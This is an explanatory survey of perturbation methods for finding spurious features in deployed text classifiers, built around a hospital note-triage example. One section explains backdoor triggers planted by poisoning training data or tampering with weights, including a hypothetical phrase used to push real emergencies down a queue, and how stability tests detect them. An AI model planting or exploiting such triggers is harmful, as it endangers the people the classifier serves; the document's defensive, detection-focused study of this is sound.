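# Detecting Spurious Input Features in Deployed Text Classifiers Through Input Perturbation

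## What a spurious feature is and what perturbation can show

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, detectors of abusive comments and systems that rank hospital notes by urgency. Developers train most classifiers on texts that people have already labelled, using an algorithm that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Some newer classifiers are general language models that a developer has prompted, or trained further, to answer with one label from a list. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes the output of a neural classifier as a probability for each possible class, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, a hospital note that gets 0.83 for "urgent" and 0.17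 for "routine" is labelled "urgent". Some systems pass on only the label, without the probabilities.

A classifier can predict the right label from the wrong evidence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) gives the example of a film review classifier, which can ignore the prose and rely on the rating, so that "7 out of 10" produces a positive label even after the rest of the review is rewritten as a complaint. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple model that gives every word a numerical weight. The name Spielberg got a strongly positive weight, and Steven Seagal's name got a more negative weight than the word "failure".

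A spurious feature is a property of the text, such as a name or a rating, that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide it. The usual way to find out whether a classifier relies on one is perturbation, which means deliberately changing an input text to see how the prediction changes.

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that sorts incoming notes into "urgent" and "routine". Its developers trained it on 10,000 old notes, 4,000 of them urgent. Some notes open with "Seen in Clinic B", a template phrase that the clinic's software inserts automatically. Clinic B is an ordinary outpatient clinic, but the hospital was sending its overflow emergencies there when the training notes were written, so 1,800 of the 2,000 notes with the phrase were urgent. The phrase is a spurious feature because it carries no information about the patient's condition. If Clinic B had been the hospital's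 chest-pain unit, the counts could have been exactly the same, but a doctor might well defend giving the phrase some weight.

The word "should" in the definition requires a judgement about the task. Wang and Culotta had human annotators judge whether, all else being equal, one would expect each word to be a determining factor in the label. Two annotators agreed on 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations, so agreement may be lower on medical notes, which contain many abbreviations. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the theoretical reason why statistics cannot replace the annotators. Using a toy grammar for restaurant reviews, he shows that a word carries no information about the label only when several frequencies in the language balance perfectly, including how often positive and negative reviewers use negation. This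 almost never happens in real text, so nearly every word correlates with some label. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "amazing" can reverse the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with another dish leaves it unchanged, a property called counterfactual invariance. Deciding which replacements should matter requires knowledge of the subject.

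### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem

Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, labelled texts that they set aside at random before training. Suppose a crude classifier used only the Clinic B phrase, labelling a note "urgent" if it contains the phrase and "routine" otherwise. It would get 1,800 + 5,800 = 7,600 of the 10,000 training notes right, or 76%, against 60% for a classifier that always outputs "routine". It would also score about 76% on a random held-out sample, because the phrase appears there in about the same proportions. A realistic classifier would combine the phrase with the symptoms and score higher, and the phrase would help raise its score.

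The crude rule starts to do damage when the overflow ends. If only 200 of the next 2,000 notes with the phrase are urgent, and nothing else changes, it drops to 60% and puts 1,800 routine patients in the urgent queue.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three features are enough to classify both the training pictures and the held-out ones: shape, the number of white pixels, and position in the frame. Position works because the stars always appeared in two of the corners and the moons in the other two. Testing on similar pictures therefore cannot show which feature a network uses. When the researchers moved the objects around, their network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position. They also describe a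 model that detected pneumonia on X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

One can sometimes calculate how accurate a classifier could be if it relied only on such a cue. *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems*, a study of ultrasound images, pooled two collections, one of which contained no malignant cases. A classifier that recognised only which collection an image came from and answered with that collection's majority label would get 5,479 of 6,905 images right, or 79.35%, a higher accuracy than five of the study's eleven models achieved. The pooled accuracy therefore could not rule out that the models took this shortcut, though the calculation does not prove that any of them did.

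For text, the closest real counterpart to Clinic B comes from the Social History Annotation Corpus, an existing collection of clinical notes from two sources, which Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, pooled and resampled for their experiments. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the notes from one source and 19.8% of those from the other, probably because of how each site had sampled its notes. The researchers trained classifiers on a mixture with a similar imbalance and then varied the imbalance in the test data. The score of a plain word-based classifier ranged from 0.87 to 0.95 (on a scale where 1 is perfect), and it fell as more of the positive cases came from the source where they had been rare. A version that corrected for the source stayed between 0.90 and 0.94. The loss is modest, but a test set with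 the original proportions would have hidden it. (The "backdoor adjustment" of the title is a term from causal inference and has nothing to do with attackers.)

### Association, use and planted triggers

A feature can be associated with a label in the training data without the classifier using it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports a word pattern with an odds ratio of 10 that neither of the two models tested relied on. In the hospital's training notes, the odds of "urgent" are 9 to 1 with the phrase and about 0.38 to 1 without it, an odds ratio of roughly 24. Training may still give the phrase little weight if the symptoms in the notes predict urgency well enough. Two classifiers trained on identical notes may also differ in how much they rely on the phrase.

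Filippova and Ebert obtained firm evidence that a model used a shortcut. They inserted two nonsense words, "zeroa" and "onea", into some sentences in a set of film reviews, and wherever both appeared, the order of the two words determined the label. A model trained on the mixture scored 100% on test sentences that all contained the pair, while a model trained only on the original sentences scored no better than chance on them. Accuracy was informative here because only the shortcut could give the answer in this test set, which the researchers could build because they knew the shortcut in advance.

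An attacker can do much the same thing in secret. A trigger is a word, phrase or style planted in training so that any text containing it gets a label the attacker chose. A backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, is the behaviour that the trigger sets off in an otherwise accurate classifier. In Gao and colleagues' formal definition, a clean input x gets its correct label with high probability, while x with the trigger added gets the attacker's label whatever x was. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with training data, or by altering the weights when a supplier distributes or updates the model. In the hospital, someone might add a few hundred notes with an odd phrase and the label "routine" to the training set, and later use the phrase to push a real emergency down the list.

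Early attacks on text classifiers used particular words or phrases as triggers. Later ones, according to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), used sentence structure, writing style, and even the way a particular model paraphrases text. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds in its glossary that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would harm the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't reveal a trigger, since the held-out notes don't contain it. The Clinic B phrase goes undetected for a different reason, which is that it appears in the held-out notes in the same proportions as in the training notes.

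*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a feature that was already there. An attacker may not need to plant anything, since a tennis ball in the picture already works as a trigger for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports small patches that act as triggers in image models with clean training data. Both papers are about images, but the first paper's argument does not seem to depend on that. A tester can therefore use perturbation to establish that a label depends on a phrase, but not to find out who put the phrase in the training notes. That requires other evidence, such as records of where the notes came from.

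### Two opposite signatures

Perturbation tests come in two kinds, and a result that is a warning in one is a pass in the other. In a removal test, the tester removes a named feature without changing the text's meaning and measures how far the prediction moves. The correct label stays the same, so a change in the prediction is a warning. In a stability test, the tester destroys most of the text and checks whether the prediction stays the same. If it does, that is a warning, because little remains to justify the original label.

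A short note from the hospital, for example, reads, "Seen in Clinic B. Hay fever, mild, sleeping well. Continue tablets. Review in six months. Dictated but not read." The case is plainly routine. The table gives invented probabilities of "urgent" for two classifiers, one that relies on the symptoms and another on the phrase.

| Version of the note | Relies on symptoms | Relies on the phrase |
|---|---|---|
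| Original | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| "Seen in Clinic B" removed (removal test) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| "Dictated but not read" removed (control edit) | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Phrase kept, most other words replaced, five copies (stability test) | 0.15, 0.71, 0.34, 0.88, 0.22 | 0.94, 0.91, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 |

The third row shows a control edit, which is a change of the same size that leaves the suspected feature alone. It tests whether the classifier reacts to any cut, whatever the words. The control edit changes the second classifier's output by 0.01, compared with 0.82 for cutting the phrase, so cutting text does not by itself explain the larger change. In the last row, one of the copies might read "Seen in Clinic B. Ankle, potassium, sleeping upstairs. Continue wound." No sensible reader could rank that by urgency. The first classifier's predictions scatter, as they should, but the second classifier's confidence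 stays as high as before.

Both removal tests and stability tests can mislead. A removal test can show no effect even though the classifier relies on where a note was written, because another mark of Clinic B, such as its telephone number, is still in the text. A stability test can give a false positive if the classifier labels all gibberish "routine". It can also miss a real but weak feature. If a phrase adds 0.1 to the probability of "urgent", random variation among the scrambled copies will hide its effect, whereas a removal test over many notes could detect it.

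For this reason the stability test suits triggers best. An attacker wants a trigger that overrides everything else in the text, and that same strength keeps the prediction fixed under scrambling. STRIP-ViTA, the detection method of Gao and colleagues, is based on this idea. The test works only if the trigger survives the scrambling. A word or short phrase will survive in some of the copies, but a writing style that runs through the whole text probably will not. The advantage of the stability test is that the tester does not need to know what to look for, whereas a removal test cannot begin until someone has named a feature.

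### What the tester has to work with

The choice of test also depends on access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access covers the weights and internal calculations, and "outside-the-box" access covers training data, code and documentation. They argue that the other two allow far more scrutiny than black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, and notes its major advantage, that the results reflect how the system will behave in use. Perturbation tests need only black-box access.

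| What the tester has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Removal tests that count flipped labels; stability tests that count the scrambled copies keeping the label |
| Class probabilities | The same tests with the size of each movement, including shifts too small to flip a label |
| Weights | Estimates of how much each word contributed to a prediction, as a source of candidate features |
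| Training data | Counts of which words and phrases go with which labels |
| A clean calibration set | A threshold for flagging texts, and an estimate of how often it flags harmless ones |

The definitions of "black-box" and "gray-box" access are not fully settled. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) counts access to validation data as "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for defences that use only queries, as its own does. By that standard, the method of Gao and colleagues is gray-box because it needs a small set of clean samples, even though it doesn't use the model's internals. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) also needs a clean set, plus the model's weights, gradients and attention values, but no knowledge of the trigger. It is therefore safer to check which rows of the table a detection method requires than to rely on its label.

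The calibration set in the last row consists of clean texts, meaning texts without the trigger or spurious feature under test, but a tester who does not know the feature cannot check that the texts are clean. Triggers have to be rare, so the risk of including one is small. The Clinic B phrase, however, appeared in a fifth of the hospital's training notes, so a few hundred notes drawn from the archive would contain dozens of examples. With a threshold set on those notes, the classifier's fixed response to the phrase would pass as normal. Screening single texts is therefore a defence against rare spurious features, while common ones need removal tests.

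### The order of work

A tester first looks for candidate features in the training data or the weights. If neither is available, the tester asks people who know how the texts are produced, such as the clerk who knows what Clinic B's software inserts. Removal tests with control edits then show which candidates the classifier uses. Since no list of candidates is complete, the tester also screens incoming texts one at a time, mostly with stability tests. Before anyone acts on a flag, the tester needs to validate the tests on texts where the answer is known, measuring the false-alarm rate (the share of clean texts flagged) and the miss rate (the share of texts with the trigger or feature that are not flagged). The tester keeps monitoring for as long as the classifier is in use, because hospitals change their templates and a new template can add a phrase that nobody has tested.

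## Finding candidate features

A tester who does not know what a classifier has learned needs a list of candidate features before running any removal test. One way to build the list is to find the words that affect the predictions most, then select those that should not affect them. Researchers developed most of the methods for this between 2016 and 2024 and tested them mainly on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and similar models. These are far smaller than the language models behind the newest classifiers.

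### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest way to measure a word's importance is to delete it and record how far the probability of the predicted label falls. In an invented example, the hospital's classifier gives the note "Clinic B. Mild rash, no fever" a probability of 0.91 for "urgent".

| Deleted word | Probability of "urgent" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | – |
| Clinic | 0.55 | 0.36 |
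| Mild | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Rash | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| No | 0.96 | −0.05 |

"Clinic" stands out because deleting it lowers the probability of "urgent" by 0.36, to 0.55. The label is still "urgent", so a tester who sees only labels would miss the effect. Deleting "no" raises the probability, as it should, because the shortened note reports a fever. A large change in probability is therefore a reason to examine a word, but not yet evidence of a fault, because these deletions, unlike a removal test, can change the note's meaning. A 200-word note takes 201 queries, one for the full note and one for each deletion.

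The tester averages each word's score over many texts to get a list for the whole classifier. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) introduced a version that also covers phrases and the model's internal units. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) gives its formula, which uses the loss S = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label. An item's importance is the average, over all texts, of (S before − S after) / S before, where "before" and "after" refer to erasing the item. Ignoring the sign, a fall in P from 0.91 to 0.55 counts as a change of 5.3, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.24 counts as only 1.8. The formula therefore gives more weight to words that matter in texts where the classifier was already confident.

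*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* also recommends looking at deletions that improve a decision, because they point to parts of the input the model should have ignored. The mild rash is a routine complaint, so deleting "Clinic" brings the prediction closer to the correct label. A tester with labelled notes can search the classifier's mistakes for words whose deletion has the same effect.

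### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes many words at once. The tester makes many copies of one text, each with a random selection of words missing, and records the classifier's probability for each copy. The tester then fits a simple linear model to these results, which gives each word a coefficient. The words with the largest coefficients count as the important ones. LIME needs no access to the classifier's weights.

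*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 92.4% test accuracy. LIME's explanations revealed a quirk of the collection that made the task much easier than it would be in real use, which was not obvious from the accuracy or the raw posts. These explanations are estimates, however, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Because the perturbed copies are random, it makes sense to run LIME more than once before trusting a ranking.

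### When two phrases hide each other

Deleting one piece of text at a time fails when the text contains two cues and either is enough to produce the prediction, as can happen with Clinic B's template phrase and telephone number. The probabilities are again invented.

| What the note contains | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Phrase and telephone number | 0.93 |
| Phrase only | 0.93 |
| Telephone number only | 0.93 |
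| Neither | 0.11 |

Both cues get a deletion score of zero, although together they account for the whole prediction.

LIME does better because some of its copies lack both cues. If each cue has an even chance of being removed, copies with the phrase average 0.93 and those without it average 0.52, so the phrase gets a coefficient of 0.41. The telephone number gets the same. If each cue is removed from only one copy in ten, the coefficient falls to 0.08. With four interchangeable cues for Clinic B and even chances of removal, each would get about 0.10, and a tester might well overlook all four.

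In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for a "sufficient input subset", a minimal group of words that keeps the decision when everything else is masked. They find it by masking words step by step. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) gives four conditions for a complete collection of such groups: no two groups overlap, each group alone reaches a chosen probability, no smaller part of a group reaches it, and neither do the words left over. With a threshold of 0.90, the phrase would form one group and the telephone number another, and the rest of the note would stay at 0.11.

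This requires more queries. A straightforward search tries every remaining word at each step, which takes about 20,000 queries for a 200-word note. Masking whole sentences first would reduce the number considerably.

### Telling spurious words from genuine ones

All of these scores place "chest pain" and "Clinic B" on the same scale, so a person still has to decide which words should influence the classifier's prediction. Researchers have tried to automate part of that decision.

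Wang and Culotta used a second classifier, which sorts words instead of texts. They started with the 270 to 366 words that had the largest weights in each of four datasets. For each sentence containing one of these words, they searched the data for the most similar sentence without it, comparing up to five words on either side of the word. They then subtracted the second sentence's label from the first's, with positive as 1 and negative as −1. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", was negative, so the difference was 2. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" and its match, "it works under the direction of Kevin", were both positive, so the difference was 0. The average over all pairs estimates the word's treatment effect, meaning how much the label changes when only that word changes.

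Close matches are often missing, so the word classifier also used features such as the similarity of the matches, which was especially informative. Wang and Culotta trained it on words they had labelled by hand, between 113 and 264 per dataset. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random spurious word as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.66 for Kindle reviews, 0.69 for tweets, 0.78 for film reviews and 0.82 for Wikipedia comments. Word classifiers trained on one dataset and applied to another with the same task scored between 0.70 and 0.74, so a tester may be able to reuse hand labels from another dataset.

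These scores are good enough to rank words for human review, but not to replace the reviewers. The method assumes that if a word is genuine, the data will contain a near-identical sentence that lacks the word and has the opposite label. Many of the errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches, and a hospital archive contains many rare words that matter.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) used a second dataset instead of hand-labelled training words. They took each word's importance from BERT's attention scores, internal weights that govern how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a text, and lowered the scores of words that occurred only a few times. They then ran the same classifier on texts from another source, such as restaurant reviews for a film-review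 classifier, and subtracted each word's importance there from its importance in the original dataset. "Spielberg" rises to the top of the resulting list because it matters only in film reviews, while "good" drops out because it matters in both.

Words like "delicious" are a problem for this comparison because they are good evidence in one dataset but rarely occur in the other. The researchers therefore finally replaced each candidate word with words close in meaning ("Spielberg" with "Lee" or "Scott", "bread" with "loaf") and measured the change in accuracy. They removed words whose replacement made little difference. Three human annotators then judged each remaining word. The table gives the share of the 50 highest-ranked words that the annotators considered spurious.

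| Reviews | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After swapping words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 95% | 95% |

For films, the swaps produced nearly all of the improvement, but two thirds of the final list was still wrong. The kitchen list was easy because brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart dominated it from the start. In a separate test on biographies of surgeons and physicians, where the data strongly linked gender to occupation, the method ranked six of the twelve known gendered words in its top ten and nine in its top fifty.

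The comparison works only if a spurious word is absent from the second dataset or unimportant there. Notes from another hospital would not mention Clinic B, so the comparison would identify that phrase as a candidate. But if both hospitals used software that inserted the same line into urgent notes, that line would look as genuine as "chest pain". A tester should therefore choose a comparison dataset produced with different software and working habits. Two departments of one hospital may not differ enough.

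*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) removes the need for a second dataset by comparing the language model before and after it is trained as a classifier. The researchers trained a model on Amazon reviews selected so that "movie" was associated with negative labels. The words closest to "movie" in the model's internal representation included "film" and "music" before training, and "disappointing" and "fooled" afterwards. The researchers score a word by how far the predictions for its 100 nearest neighbours shift. "Movie" scored 67.4 and "film" scored 0.03. On film reviews, their annotators judged 53% of the top 50 words spurious, compared with the 32% that Wang and colleagues reported.

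That comparison is loose because it involves different annotators. The words they accepted as spurious also include "not" and "problem", which many people would count as evidence of a bad review. The method requires the weights of both versions of the model and assumes that the original version was free of the association.

### Judging the words automatically

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Nguyen Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents TOKI, a program meant to judge without a human reader whether a correct prediction rests mainly on words related to the label. TOKI runs LIME on the training texts that the classifier got right and collects the important words for each label. It groups these words by meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together), and keeps the groups near the label's name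 as keywords. For a new prediction, it checks whether each important word is closer to a keyword or to a rejected word. If the words closer to rejected words have more total importance, TOKI marks the prediction as untrustworthy.

The researchers tested TOKI on about 6,000 predictions from ten models, with reference labels derived from human judgements or annotations. TOKI agreed with the labels in 88% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset, while a simple rule based on the classifier's confidence agreed in 62% to 86%. The paper's abstract reports 142% higher accuracy, which does not match these results. In three of the four datasets, 87% to 92% of the predictions were trustworthy, so a program that always answered "trustworthy" would have agreed with the labels about as often as TOKI did. TOKI caught 64% to 78% of the untrustworthy predictions, which is a more useful measure of its performance.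 The most convincing result comes from the fourth dataset, of social media posts about mental health, where only 62% of the predictions were trustworthy and TOKI agreed with the labels in 88% of cases.

Plain word deletion gave weaker results than LIME, with agreement between 74% and 88% on the three datasets where the researchers tried both. But judging 3,306 hate-speech predictions on a laptop took 82 minutes with deletion and more than five days with LIME, which used 5,000 copies of every text. For a first pass over a large archive, deletion may be the only practical choice.

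TOKI assumes that good evidence is close to the label's name in everyday language, which suits "sport" or "negative" better than "urgent". A potassium level of 6.9 is an excellent reason to call a note urgent, but a general-purpose embedding may not place it near the word "urgent". A template line reading "Emergency Department printer 2" would probably pass as good evidence.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues also give an example in which word swaps failed to reveal a classifier's reliance on irrelevant words. The classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative, but "back", "the", "anything" and "through" were among its most important words. Replacing ten of the highlighted words with synonyms left the label unchanged. Removing some of the irrelevant words changed the label to positive, even though the complaints were still there. A spurious word can therefore go undetected in the last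 step of Wang and colleagues' method, so it's safer to also try deleting a suspect word before ruling it out.

### Suspects with no meaning of their own

Testers reading a list of important words tend to skip stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "of" that mainly serve grammar, and some discard them beforehand. This is risky because stop words alone can help a model predict the label. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) reduced each text to its stop words, shuffled them, and trained BERT models on the result. On six datasets where guessing would give 50% accuracy, the models scored from 57.8% to 77.3%, with the highest score on Yelp reviews. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, since the standard stop word list they used includes "not" and "no".

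To find out whether an ordinary classifier uses these words, the researchers trained BERT on complete film reviews and then tested it on shuffled stop words, where it scored 57.7%. Its predictions on normal texts from other sources showed only a mild bias towards the stop-word pattern, while a similar network without BERT's pretraining on general text showed a stronger bias. Deleting words one at a time would probably not reveal a feature like this, because it is spread over dozens of words that each contribute very little. A tester can look for it by deleting all the stop words at once, and can test length, punctuation and layout the same way.

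### Words that flip a label when inserted

Deletion can only find words that are already in the text. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) test words that don't appear in it. They noticed that many successful attacks on classifiers changed a single word, and often the same one. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly caused business news to be classified as technology news.

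A word's flip capability, κ (kappa), is the share of correctly classified sentences in which substituting it for a single existing word can flip the label. Every position in the sentence is tried in turn. The classifier's robustness, ρ (rho), is 1 minus the average κ over the whole vocabulary, so a higher ρ is better. For example, a vocabulary of three words with κ of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.03 would give a ρ of 0.84. Computing κ exactly for two BERT classifiers took 197 and 115 hours on a graphics processor. A faster way to estimate κ is available, but it needs the model's weights.

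On news articles, 95% of the vocabulary could flip at least 6.5% of the sentences, and the strongest 0.1% of words reached 38.7%. On film reviews, the figures were 12.4% and 49.4%. The paper was published in a journal in July 2025. MIT's news article about it, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), writes ρ as "p". It also attributes almost half of all label reversals to the strongest 0.1% of words, but the paper's percentages measure the share of sentences that words could flip.

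A word can have a high κ without being spurious, because κ does not account for meaning. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" should change a review's label. The attack that Xu and colleagues built on κ keeps only fluent sentences that stay close to the original, and human annotators agreed that the correct label was unchanged in 87% of the news examples and 93% of the film reviews. Words that change the classifier's prediction under those conditions are much stronger candidates.

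A planted trigger probably wouldn't stand out by its κ. In a balanced set of reviews, a trigger that turned everything positive would flip all the negative reviews and none of the positive ones, for a κ of about 50%. The strongest words in the film-review classifier came close to that, even though nobody had tampered with it. The general fragility also complicates the word swaps of Wang and colleagues, since some predictions will change whatever word the tester puts in, and control edits are the obvious way to address this.

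Most of these searches rank single words, but template lines and many triggers are longer. "Clinic" and "B" may each look harmless because they also occur in ordinary notes. A tester who has the training data could find the full phrase immediately by counting how often each opening line appears with each label. Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* instead has a language model propose the candidates.

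## Testing whether the classifier uses a named feature

A tester who suspects that the classifier relies on the phrase "Seen in Clinic B" can state exactly how it should treat that phrase. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses Z for the information that should not affect the prediction, and X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases of zero probability. In the hospital, Z is the clinic, X(B) is the note a doctor wrote in Clinic B, and X(D) is the note the same doctor would have written about the same patient in Clinic D. The classifier should give both notes the same probability of "urgent".

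Nobody can look up the second note, so a removal test approximates it by deleting the phrase. The deletion tests only part of the requirement, because the Clinic D note would also have a different telephone number and perhaps a different layout. An invariant classifier can also be a bad one. A classifier that labels every note "routine" is perfectly invariant, and when Veitch and colleagues pushed one of their models too far toward invariance, it gave every text the same label.

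### Why the direction of cause matters

An archive contains no counterfactual notes, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for ordinary data. The implications depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Readers vote a product review "helpful" after reading it, so the text causes the label. A film reviewer forms an opinion first and writes the review to explain it, so the star rating causes the text. The hospital's labels could fit either case. If a nurse labelled each note by reading it, the text caused the label. If the label records how ill the patient turned out to be, the label caused the text, because the illness came first and the note describes it.

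When the label causes the text, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same true label. When the text causes the label, and some common cause links the label to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z across all texts. (If the link comes instead from how someone selected the texts, such as keeping only films with at least 100 reviews, the within-label rule applies again, provided that the part of the text unaffected by Z is enough to predict the label.)

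These two rules generally conflict. Suppose the hospital's labels record the patient's condition, and a classifier that does not use the phrase marks 85% of truly urgent notes and 10% of truly routine notes as urgent. In the training notes, 90% of those with the phrase were urgent, compared with 27.5% of the rest. The classifier would therefore mark 77.5% of notes with the phrase as urgent and 30.6% of those without it. It satisfies the within-label rule exactly, but a tester who required equal rates across all notes would wrongly reject it.

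The same choice arises in training. Veitch and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the difference between the predictions for texts with and without the feature, measured either overall or within each label. In one experiment, they altered "the" and "a" in clothing reviews (for instance, "the" became "thexxxxx") so that they carried a spurious signal about the rating. They trained BERT on the altered reviews, then reversed the signal in each review. With the within-label penalty, which suits ratings, only 1.4% of predicted labels changed. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and accuracy fell. In another experiment where the within-label penalty was also the suitable one, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to the irrelevant words than no penalty did.

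Invariance can also help when a classifier moves to a new setting. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant classifier that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant classifier wherever only the spurious association has changed. This always holds in their model when the label causes the text. When the text causes the label, it needs further assumptions, such as that Z has no real bearing on the label. The proof also requires the overall share of each label to stay the same. It would apply to the hospital if the overflow emergencies moved from Clinic B to Clinic D, but not if they stopped coming, because the share of urgent notes would then fall from 40% to 24%. In the experiments, ordinary classifiers lost accuracy quickly as the association reversed, and one did worse than guessing. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty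 lost much less accuracy but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

Requiring a classifier to be invariant to a feature sometimes means losing real information. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and longer reviews may be more helpful. A helpfulness classifier that must be invariant to enthusiasm has to give up the evidence from length, even if it would be useful in every setting.

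Comparing prediction rates in an archive requires no edits to the notes, but it can't settle whether the classifier uses the phrase. The rates may be equal because the phrase's effects cancel out across notes. They may also differ for another reason, for example because urgent patients in Clinic B were sicker than urgent patients elsewhere. The tester has to change the phrase to separate its effect from that of everything that comes with it.

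### From candidates to executable rules

Ravuru and Srivastava describe UNMASK, a procedure for finding candidate features and confirming that a classifier uses them. They tested it mainly on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first sentence, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs.

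They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, batches of 40 examples without their labels and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch. Each pattern came with a rule that a computer can evaluate as true or false on any text. One rule is true if the hypothesis contains a negation word from a fixed list, and another if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. For the hospital, the rule would be true if the note contains "Seen in Clinic B". Writing each candidate pattern as a rule ensures that everyone counts the same thing at every later stage.

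Such rules often contain mistakes. For example, a rule meant to find the word "no" might also match "normal". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each rule's results on the original examples against the rule's description, and GPT-4o rewrote the rules that failed.

| Stage | Features remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidates proposed | 625 |
| After removing duplicate descriptions | 395 |
| After checking and repairing the rules | 301 |
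| After merging similar rules that cover the same texts | 172 |
| After statistical tests and ranking | 10 |
| After the screen on conflicting texts | 10 on both models |
| Confirmed by edits | 9 on BERT, 6 on RoBERTa |

The statistical tests check whether a rule and a label occur together more often than chance would explain. Fisher's exact test takes the four counts (for the phrase, 1,800 urgent and 200 routine notes contain it, while 2,200 urgent and 5,800 routine notes do not) and calculates how likely such a lopsided table would be if the phrase and the label were unrelated. Testing 172 rules against three labels requires 516 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 26 would pass by chance even if no rule were related to any label.

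Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flukes among the results that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/516, which is about 0.0001 for the smallest. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and repeated the test on a held-out 30% of the examples. They excluded rules that were true for more than 90% of a label's texts, since these might be part of what the label means. They then ranked the remaining rules by odds ratio, coverage and precision and kept the top ten.

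The first stage that uses the trained classifier is a screen on texts where the feature and the true label disagree. In the hospital example, these are the 200 routine notes that contain the phrase. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 60 of them (30%) as urgent, compared with 464 (8%) of the 5,800 routine notes without the phrase. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance (z = 10.8), so the phrase would pass the screen.

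This screen is essentially the within-label comparison of Veitch and colleagues. A text with one suspicious pattern often contains others, and neither method shows which of them the classifier is using. On MNLI, all ten features passed the screen on both models, including the four that edits later failed to confirm on RoBERTa.

### Making the edits

For each feature, GPT-4o edited texts as little as possible to remove the feature without changing the correct label. The procedure then checked that the rule came out false on the edited text and that Qwen3-32B, without being told the intended label, assigned that label. If either check failed, GPT-4o tried again with a description of the problem.

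In one published example, about temples in Nepal, the original hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples use the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". In the edited version, they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The pair is still a contradiction, and the rule for negation words no longer detects one. But "cannot" is also a negation word. The rule missed it because its list contains "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit passed even though GPT-4o had been told not to swap in synonyms. If BERT reacts to negation in general, edits like this one will understate the effect. A person who reads a few dozen accepted edits would catch this kind of gap and could extend the list.

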